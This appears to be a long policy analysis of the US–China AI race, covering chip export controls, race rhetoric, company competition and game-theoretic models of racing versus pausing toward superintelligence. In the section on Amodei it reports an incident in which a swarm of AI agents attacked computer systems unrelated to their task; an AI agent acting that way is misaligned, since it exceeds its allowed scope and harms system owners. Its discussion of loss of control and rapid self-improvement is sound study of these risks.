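China's clearest reaction to the United States has been its response to the chip controls. It has steered state-linked data centres towards Huawei, limited purchases of Nvidia's H200 even when Chinese developers were short of chips, and promised "extraordinary measures" to master chipmaking. Beijing wanted self-reliance before the controls, but limiting purchases during a shortage is hard to explain unless it expected Washington to cut off the supply again. In 2025 it also summoned Nvidia over a suspected hidden capability in the company's chips, which Nvidia denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) took the summons as a sign of a harder push for self-sufficiency.

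These decisions changed China's spending and its choice of suppliers. They probably slowed its best models in the short run, because developers had to work with weaker chips. A government trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would have allowed H200 imports. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns of a "snowball effect", in which harsher American controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan. This forecast is about conflict between states, and it could come true even if China's leaders didn't care about AGI.

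The United States has reacted strongly too. Its export controls are an attempt to slow a rival, which is also a way of competing. DeepSeek's R1 then strengthened the argument in January 2025. Within days, Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957.

*The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how American officials, Chinese state media, and users of Reddit and its Chinese counterpart Zhihu discussed DeepSeek. American officials took the Nvidia chips behind DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that US export controls leaked and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took them as proof that the controls had failed. Reddit users discussed Nvidia's share price, and engineers on Zhihu who cheered DeepSeek also noted that it still depended on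 Nvidia's software.

R1 also affected companies. Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's methods (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The Wire China credits Chinese open models with changing decisions by OpenAI and other American companies about releasing their own. Both are examples of companies responding to a foreign competitor, but neither shows that anyone cut safety work.

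Other supposed effects of R1 are doubtful. Sacks said the model proved Trump right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report basic safety information. But Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so officials were using the model to justify a decision they had already made.

The most direct official statement about trading safety for speed comes from Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. He ordered the military to integrate AI into a variety of its systems and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that AI doesn't quite do what people intend. If the military follows this, it will accept more risk in order to move faster. But Hegseth was writing about AI in weapons and other military systems, so this doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI tests its models less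 because of China.

Some American decisions don't fit a race to AGI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China at about the time it published the Action Plan. The administration later allowed H200 sales too. Rendall and colleagues conclude from such loosening that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture either.

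### Racing against the company next door

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that there is a race to AGI, but it is between American companies. Planned spending supports their argument. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. No Chinese company's spending is close to this. A company worried only about China could feel fairly safe with a seven-month lead, but Arbel and Tokson observe that the leading laboratories swap places in the rankings every month. An American developer that paused for three months would probably lose customers to other American developers long before a Chinese one caught up.

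Amodei's proposal also suggests that he sees the pressure this way. He said voluntary action by one company would not be enough and asked first for common standards among democracies. But he wanted negotiations with "authoritarian powers" as well, so he evidently thinks China affects how far American companies can slow down.

Competition between companies and competition between countries are hard to separate completely. Chinese developers sell capable models at a fraction of American prices, which makes them commercial rivals regardless of what Beijing wants. If American companies agreed to slow down together, the Chinese developers behind them would become their main competition. Aalok Mehta of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told AFP that the fear of being the only one to slow down affects both laboratories and countries. So far, there is much better evidence that it affects laboratories.

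### Could the story make itself true?

Believing there is a race can start one. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which one country takes a step it considers defensive, the other sees a threat and responds, and the first treats the response as proof that it was right. Liu and Widder describe a similar loop within each country. Officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, and people later cite the resulting data centres and controls as evidence that the race is real.

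The worry predates ChatGPT. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), citing a 2018 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave, says that talk of an AI race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. The 2019 paper adds that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

Parts of this loop have clearly happened with chips. The United States restricted sales, China invested more in replacing them, and American officials now cite Huawei's progress in arguments about what to sell next. There is also some evidence of the loop in AI safety. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety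 guardrails. This is one person's comment, but it describes how the loop would work.

American talk of a race and American chip controls have not so far produced a Chinese sprint to ASI. Chinese leaders have heard American officials describe a race since at least 2021 and have faced broad chip controls since 2022, yet the five-year plan they adopted in 2026 mentions only "exploring" AGI. Nor is American rhetoric the only source of China's competitive outlook, which was already plain in its 2017 plan. The remaining danger is that Chinese leaders will change their minds about AGI later, perhaps after an American breakthrough, and take the many American statements about a race as confirmation that they are in one.

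Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that if some leaders think superintelligence is near and others think it is science fiction, they can't agree on what they are competing for, which makes both deterrence and treaties less reliable. He asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different views of how destructive the weapons were.

### The China argument against AI rules

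Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, sets aside whether the race is real and asks whether removing rules would help a country win it. Abiri, a law professor who teaches in China, calls the idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions:

1. A country that moves faster gets a lead that lasts.
2. Removing rules makes developers much faster.
3. The lead is worth more to national security than the safety that the country gave up.

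Abiri rejects the first because the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months. Percentages like these are a poor measure, and the lag in months is mixed evidence. China matches any particular American model within about seven months, which supports Abiri. But American companies have stayed roughly that far ahead since 2023, so their overall lead has lasted.

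On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. The evidence comes largely from environmental regulation, where reviews have found small effects on competitiveness, and it may not carry over to AI. China's experience may be more relevant. Its filing rules delayed chatbots in 2023, but Chinese companies have built models close to the frontier.

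On the third, Abiri warns that weaker rules would make cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrolled AI more likely, and that these would also harm the country that removed the rules. This is plausible, but it depends on how well each rule works, since a badly designed testing requirement could cause delays without preventing any harm.

Companies and their allies have used the China argument against specific laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. The China argument may have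 helped the campaign without deciding the result.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a large budget bill. The head of a technology trade group called the ban important in the race against China, and supporters ran advertisements saying that China must not get the upper hand. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. So the argument about a race with China can get a measure through one chamber of Congress, but it doesn't always succeed.

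Companies keep using the story of a race with China because it supports so many of their requests to government. OpenAI's submission for the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including those on data centres and on training models with copyrighted material. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and described a "global AI competition" that policy would decide. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* finds the same argument in disputes over antitrust and data privacy, which have little to do with who builds AGI first.

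Defenders of the race framing say critics underestimate the consequences of losing. Vice President JD Vance has said that if the United States paused, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Altman and Amodei have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI first. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute asks how a one-sided American slowdown would affect allies that want non-Chinese technology.

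This argument doesn't depend on China sprinting to AGI now. If the leader stopped for a year, a rival seven months behind could take the lead, even if the rival had never tried to speed up. This is the defenders' best argument, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about who spread the race story doesn't refute it.

But the argument applies much better to long pauses than to ordinary safety rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that there is a race and argues that the United States can adopt such rules without losing it, because it has about ten times as much compute as China. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of lead, as in the Institute for Progress figures, rules that used up a tenth of American developers' compute would shorten their lead by about two weeks. A rule that delayed every new model by three months would shorten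 the lead more, at least in the public market, but would still use up less than half of a seven-month lead.

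## When do rivals race, and when do they hold back, according to formal models?

Believing there is a race can start one, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. In most models of AI races, rivals can hold back if they fear a disaster enough compared with what they would lose by coming second. The amount of fear needed varies between models, and in one model no amount is enough for rivals to hold back.

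### Two simple games

Suppose two countries each choose between racing to build superintelligence (ASI) and holding back. Each cell of the table gives the first country's payoff and then the second's, and higher numbers are better. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second country holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second races, the first gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for the second country. So both race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help unless somebody can enforce the promise.

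The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, looks very similar. These are the payoffs in the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*:

| | Second holds back | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that a country that races while the other holds back now gets 2 instead of 4. Each country would rather hold back if it is confident the other will. Holding back together is now a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone. But racing together is also an equilibrium, because a country that holds back alone gets 0.

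### How likely does doom have to be?

The danger of the technology helps decide which game the countries are in. Suppose that the first to build ASI gains W, the other country loses the same amount, and both lose D if the ASI escapes control. Call the chance of that p. If nobody builds ASI, nothing changes, so holding back together is worth zero. A country that races alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD. Holding back together is stable when this is less than zero, which happens when

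p > W / (W + D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom is below a threshold, and a country does best to race even if its rival holds back. Above the threshold it is a trust dilemma, and a country does best to hold back if its rival does too. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In both games a country should race if its rival is racing, because doom is equally likely whoever wins and racing at least offers a chance of winning.

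The formula doesn't include how bad it is to lose, so fear of a rival's victory can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing is, the riskier it is to trust the rival. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and there is a 20% chance of it, a country should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will too. If losing is also five times as bad as winning is good, the country needs to be 71% sure.

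### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice by giving each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and letting it choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

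A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, as long as they win safely, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning but makes the win more dangerous. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead would accept an 80% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it.

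The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. So does a higher μ, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when μ is high and teams know only their own capabilities. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

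The most surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own (the "no capabilities" column). Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not which route would lead to advanced AI. It poorly describes today's companies, which compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks.

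Sharing the winnings has the same effect as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a pledge by the winner to donate part of its profits. If firms pledged half, and valued the donations as much as their own profits, the effective enmity would halve. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk would fall from 67% to 42%.

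### Luck, and what rivals know

The highest score always wins in that model. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. How much a lead matters depends on "decisiveness", or m. A state that is 0.2 ahead in performance has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1 and an 88% chance if m is 10.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that the winner depends less on luck. If luck mostly determines the winner, a state gains very little by cutting corners. The atomic bomb illustrates how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The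 United States spent heavily on the project, and later went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

Learning about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and cut back on safety to win. For example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that.

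Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example for each combination of gap size (large or small) and knowledge (public or private). In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, thinking it was behind, built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. By contrast, the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its first satellite in 1957, and the United States, only four months behind, sped up.

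The examples show how the mechanism could work but don't test it, because the researchers chose one case for each combination. The missile example is also about false information, which the model leaves out.

In an extension of the model, the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Both states then take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This version seems to fit AI better, since a developer that came second would probably finish its system anyway.

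### RAND's model

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the choice to a single comparison. Two countries each develop AGI at either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to succeed, and the first to do so gets A while the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

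These are the expected payoffs for the country choosing between the rows:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and a trust dilemma if c is 3.

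If the rival accelerates, a country incurs c whatever it does, so it should accelerate too, however large c is.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive, and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country has to pick one pace and stick to it, the baseline pace is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R<sub>baseline</sub> − R<sub>accelerate</sub>

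The two R terms are a country's returns per round at each pace while its rival keeps to the baseline. In the example with a cost of 1, the part in square brackets is 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country must earn 0.11 more per round at the baseline pace than by accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it must earn 1 more, so cooperation is easier when AGI is far away. But a developer that moves faster than its rival would normally expect to earn more from its products, so the condition looks hard to meet in a prisoner's dilemma.

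Countries can do better if they respond to each other's choices. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both start at the baseline pace, and if either accelerates, both accelerate for good. When AGI is distant enough, this strategy can keep both at the baseline pace as long as each earns more per round when both hold back than when both accelerate. That condition is easier to believe, because racing is expensive. The threat weakens as AGI approaches and fewer rounds remain, and it works only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

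### When is a pause in a country's own interest?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combine luck, an unequal start and a disaster that can be far worse than losing. Their model has four main variables:

- **Capability gap (Δ):** the leader's advantage in compute, research and other resources. Zero means the countries are equal.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much better it is to win than to lose, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. (This is a different W from the one in the doom formula.)
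- **Cost of uncontrolled ASI (C):** the harm to both countries, measured against the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
- **Uncertainty (σ):** how unpredictable the race is. It is the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.2 corresponds to m = 5.

Each country either pauses, with a safety level of s = 1, or races, with s = 0.85. If a country that races wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A country that races while the other pauses gets a boost of b = (1 − s) / σ.

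Each country has two thresholds. Let Q be its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The country pauses in response to a pause if

C > [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e<sup>−b</sup>) × Q − 1

and it pauses even if its rival races when

C > [sW / (1 − s)] × (e<sup>b</sup> − 1) × Q − 1

The −1 is there because a catastrophe also costs the winner its prize, which is worth 1.

Suppose two equal countries compete for a win worth W = 1, with σ = 0.2. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 68%, but 15% of its wins end in catastrophe, which brings a loss of C. Its expected payoff is then 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C). At C = 0.5 this is 0.53, so racing is better, and at C = 1 it is 0.48, so pausing is better. Racing and pausing have equal payoffs when C is about 0.76.

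The second formula gives a threshold of 2.16. Below 0.76, both countries race. Between 0.76 and 2.16 they are in a trust dilemma, and above 2.16 each pauses whatever the other does.

| Situation (W = 1, s = 0.85) | Pauses if rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| No gap, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| No gap, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Gap of 0.2, σ = 0.2: leader | −0.05 | 0.70 |
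| Gap of 0.2, σ = 0.2: follower | 1.57 | 3.63 |
| Gap of 0.2, σ = 0.1: leader | −0.38 | 1.35 |
| Gap of 0.2, σ = 0.1: follower | 3.56 | 16.38 |

Halving σ to 0.1 raises both thresholds for equal countries, because a sprint is then more likely to work. Racing against a pausing rival gives an 82% chance of winning instead of 68%. A smaller winner's advantage lowers the thresholds, to 0.23 and 1.22 when W = 0.7 and σ = 0.2.

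A gap between the countries gives them different interests. With a gap of 0.2, σ = 0.2 and C = 1, the leader is above both of its thresholds and pauses, while the follower is below both of its thresholds and races. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Subversion". If σ is 0.1 instead, the leader is no longer willing to pause while the follower races, so both race.

In other models too, a laggard's behaviour depends on how hostile it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact, sometimes self-enforcing, in which the leader shares other discoveries and the laggard gives up the dangerous technology in return.

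When both countries "pause" in Roussel and colleagues' model, one of them still wins the race to ASI, and does so with no risk. That is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium. If a country that stopped instead had no chance of winning, and stopping together was worth 0.5 to each, a country that raced alone would expect 0.85 − 0.15C. C would then have to be above 2.33 to deter it, about three times the model's threshold of 0.76.

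The 15% risk is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Reducing the risk to 5% changes the thresholds for equal countries at σ = 0.2 to 1.21 and 1.70. They don't move further because the model assumes that a less dangerous sprint is also slower. If a country could gain a lot of speed for a small increase in risk, it would be much more tempted to race.

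### Why the models disagree

The clearest disagreement is over whether a worse catastrophe deters racing. In Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, it doesn't. Deploying AGI costs I, and with probability π the AGI is safe and worth V. Otherwise both countries suffer ruin, D. If the winner takes everything, the two payoffs are:

- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: −(1 − π)D

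The ruin term is the same in both, so it cancels when a country compares them, and the country deploys when πV is greater than I. If I is 1 and π is 0.8, it deploys once V passes 1.25. But deployment isn't worthwhile in itself until V reaches 3.75 if D is 10, or 26.25 if D is 100. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

The risk cancels out in Tan's model because the model assumes that if one country doesn't deploy, the other will, with the same risk. Tan says that the RAND model describes countries choosing before a race begins, whereas Tan's describes a race already under way. But the models give the same result for a country whose rival is already accelerating, since RAND's cost c cancels in that case too. They differ on whether both countries can still wait. Tan never compares deploying with both countries waiting,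 even though Tan's model assumes that more time for safety research makes AGI safer.

Tan also shows that the risk of catastrophe becomes a reason to hurry when a country believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If D is 10 and the country puts its own chance of safe AGI at 80% and its rival's at 70%, it gains 1 by keeping the rival from going first. This offsets the whole deployment cost, so the country would deploy even if V were almost zero.

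*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma with a simpler model. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so each country does as little of it as possible. This result is almost unavoidable because the formula has no term for a disaster. The model describes governments that worry only about their relative power.

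*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026) models a race in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome of a single round. Repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes worsen the outcome, but cooperation becomes possible when the model includes risks that accumulate over time.

The models also differ on whether a country would ever pause while its rival races. In the RAND model it never would, because one country's acceleration is enough to cause the full harm. In Roussel and colleagues' model it might, because only the winner's carelessness causes a catastrophe and the careful country could still win. The RAND assumption should seem more realistic to a country that thinks its rival's project is dangerous even if the rival comes second.

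In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues. They model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, "pacing" is an equilibrium and racing isn't. At intermediate levels of risk, both are possible.

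For example, suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Slowing to match safety lowers annual growth by 5 percentage points. Both firms are then better off slowing down if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than about 5% a year.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms restrain each other by reacting to what they see. If new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and can't react later, so they mostly use information to judge how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react to each other seems more realistic for developers that release models every few months, although rivals can't see the models that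 American companies use only internally.

### Do the models fit the United States and China?

The measured gap of about seven months can't be used directly in the formulas, because Δ has no unit of time. If we instead assume that the United States has a 90% chance of reaching ASI first, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the United States negative thresholds, so it should pause even if C is zero. China's thresholds are 2.17 and 4.70, so it should race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as a safe win is good.

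Events so far look more like the opposite. American companies are racing, and the Chinese government hasn't gathered its scarce chips for an attempt at ASI. Other parameter values can explain the American behaviour. At σ = 0.1, the United States races if China does and C is below 0.97, but then the model has China racing too. With four variables that nobody can measure, it is easy to fit the model to one country's behaviour after the fact.

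A better explanation is that the players aren't countries. There are more than two leading American companies, and they are close to each other in capability. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, both conditions make a race more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. The RAND model assumes that governments decide how fast their firms go, but Washington has so far mostly left that decision to the companies, and Chinese ministries want different things from AI. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of an American president who has to think about the next election.

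A little experimental evidence fits the prediction that followers, rather than leaders, gamble. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. In its game, unsafe development pays more in every round. Two players who always choose it would earn 68 each before counting the risk, compared with 59 each for two who always play safe, so mutual caution is better only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. But the risk in the experiment is private to each player, whereas the formal models of AI races are about a disaster that harms everyone. The behaviour of players in a short game is also a weak guide to how governments would behave.

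The most important unknown is how bad each government thinks a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is rising, and cite open letters, polls of Americans, the founding of AI safety institutes and the Biden administration's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

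Almost none of that evidence is about the Chinese government. China's official warnings about losing control of AI don't show how much economic or military advantage its leaders would give up to avoid that risk. If they aren't trying to build ASI, they would give up much less by holding back than the models assume.

American officials would need some idea of China's view even if they were sure of their own. Suppose the two countries were equal, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, and Washington put C at 1. Washington should pause if it thought Beijing also put C at 1 and would trust Washington to pause. It should race if it thought Beijing put C at 0.5.

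## Would staying ahead, or threatening sabotage, make a race safer?

Some strategists expect the United States and China to compete over AGI whatever anyone advises, so they look for ways to make the competition less dangerous. One proposal is to build a lead and use part of it for safety work. Another is to threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence (ASI). Researchers at RAND have recently suggested preparing for accidents and attacks without trying to win the race or slow it down.

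### Leading, then spending the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lead in June 2024, in a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". As Rendall and colleagues and *Against racing to AGI* present it, the argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence will give whoever controls it a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. China could still build it first, and an authoritarian government with that advantage might make its rule permanent.
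3. The United States should therefore compete hard to stay well ahead.
4. When AI starts rapidly building better AI (an "intelligence explosion"), American developers can "cash in" part of the lead by doing extra work on alignment.
5. Washington can then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defends a version of this argument but wants American developers to start slowing down now. In January he had written that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, though carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. He gives two reasons for the new emphasis: AI has improved much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it helps to build its successors, and in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems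 unrelated to their task.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants to keep the export controls while the United States seeks cooperation with China on safety.

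The current American lead is too short to provide the extra time Amodei wants for alignment work. He says that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, or perhaps nine counting unreleased models. Even one extra year would require the longer lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028.

The lead would also leave room for a longer slowdown if Chinese developers slowed down when American ones did. ChinaTalk argues that they would to some extent, because they gain so much from following close behind. If American companies limited their compute, or their use of AI to automate research, they would probably lose part of their lead but not all of it. If they held finished models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have nothing newer to learn from, and the gap might barely change. But this option, which would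 lose the least of the lead, does little about Amodei's first worry, because it doesn't slow the work inside the laboratories, where AI is already helping to build AI.

### Does racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They conclude that a country that believes these premises of the race shouldn't race.

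Their first reason is the risk of war. If ASI could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have to stop the project beforehand, because afterwards it would be too late. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger:

- The rival doesn't understand what ASI can do, which contradicts the premise.
- The project stays secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale.
- The rival thinks it can win, in which case the race is close and the United States may lose it.

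A successful project would bring its own problems. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. If the government kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have more power than elections or courts could check. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI considers loss of control and the concentration of power the two major risks of AI.

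Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to Aschenbrenner but a weaker one to people who want an ordinary technological lead. They acknowledge that the United States can keep a general advantage over China without racing to ASI. Amodei is somewhere in between. He opposes an all-out sprint, but in 2024 he called for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman think such statements give China clear reason to worry.

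Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of superintelligence. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a government would go to war to stop a rival's project. Political leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless would be an extreme step. Leaders could become more willing to attack if another country's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. But Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to slow down for safety at that point, which would give a frightened rival more time to attack.

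Rendall and colleagues also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's last step. Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or disarm China, and it is unclear how the United States could do either without unacceptable losses.

The American government would also have to want a safety regime, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that Trump has called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". But Amodei reports that a White House accord has recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with the same access as employees.

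### How decisive would a lead be?

The case for racing is much weaker if coming first brings only a modest advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the Rendall paper, point out that very advanced AI might easily defeat today's AI but have little advantage over a system only slightly behind it. In their example, a country at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29.

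A large lead would also be hard to keep. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are at about level two or three, and only level five would reliably stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival could steal the leader's model instead of developing its own. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and a country with a better model would still need time to build the factories to make them.

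An intelligence explosion could make even a short lead matter. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling it up. At that speed, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of ordinary progress, which might be enough to threaten a nuclear deterrent. But James Fearon, in Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against artificial superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very rapid progress makes a loss of control more likely, in which case no country has the advantage.

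They also doubt that a racing country would learn enough to make its AI safe. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one. Tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use unless developers can stop when a model fails, and competition makes stopping harder.

Supporters of racing answer that researchers need advanced models to learn how to control them. This was a better argument for speed in 2023 than it is now. If today's models are already as informative as Amodei says, researchers can learn a great deal from them before anyone builds the next generation.

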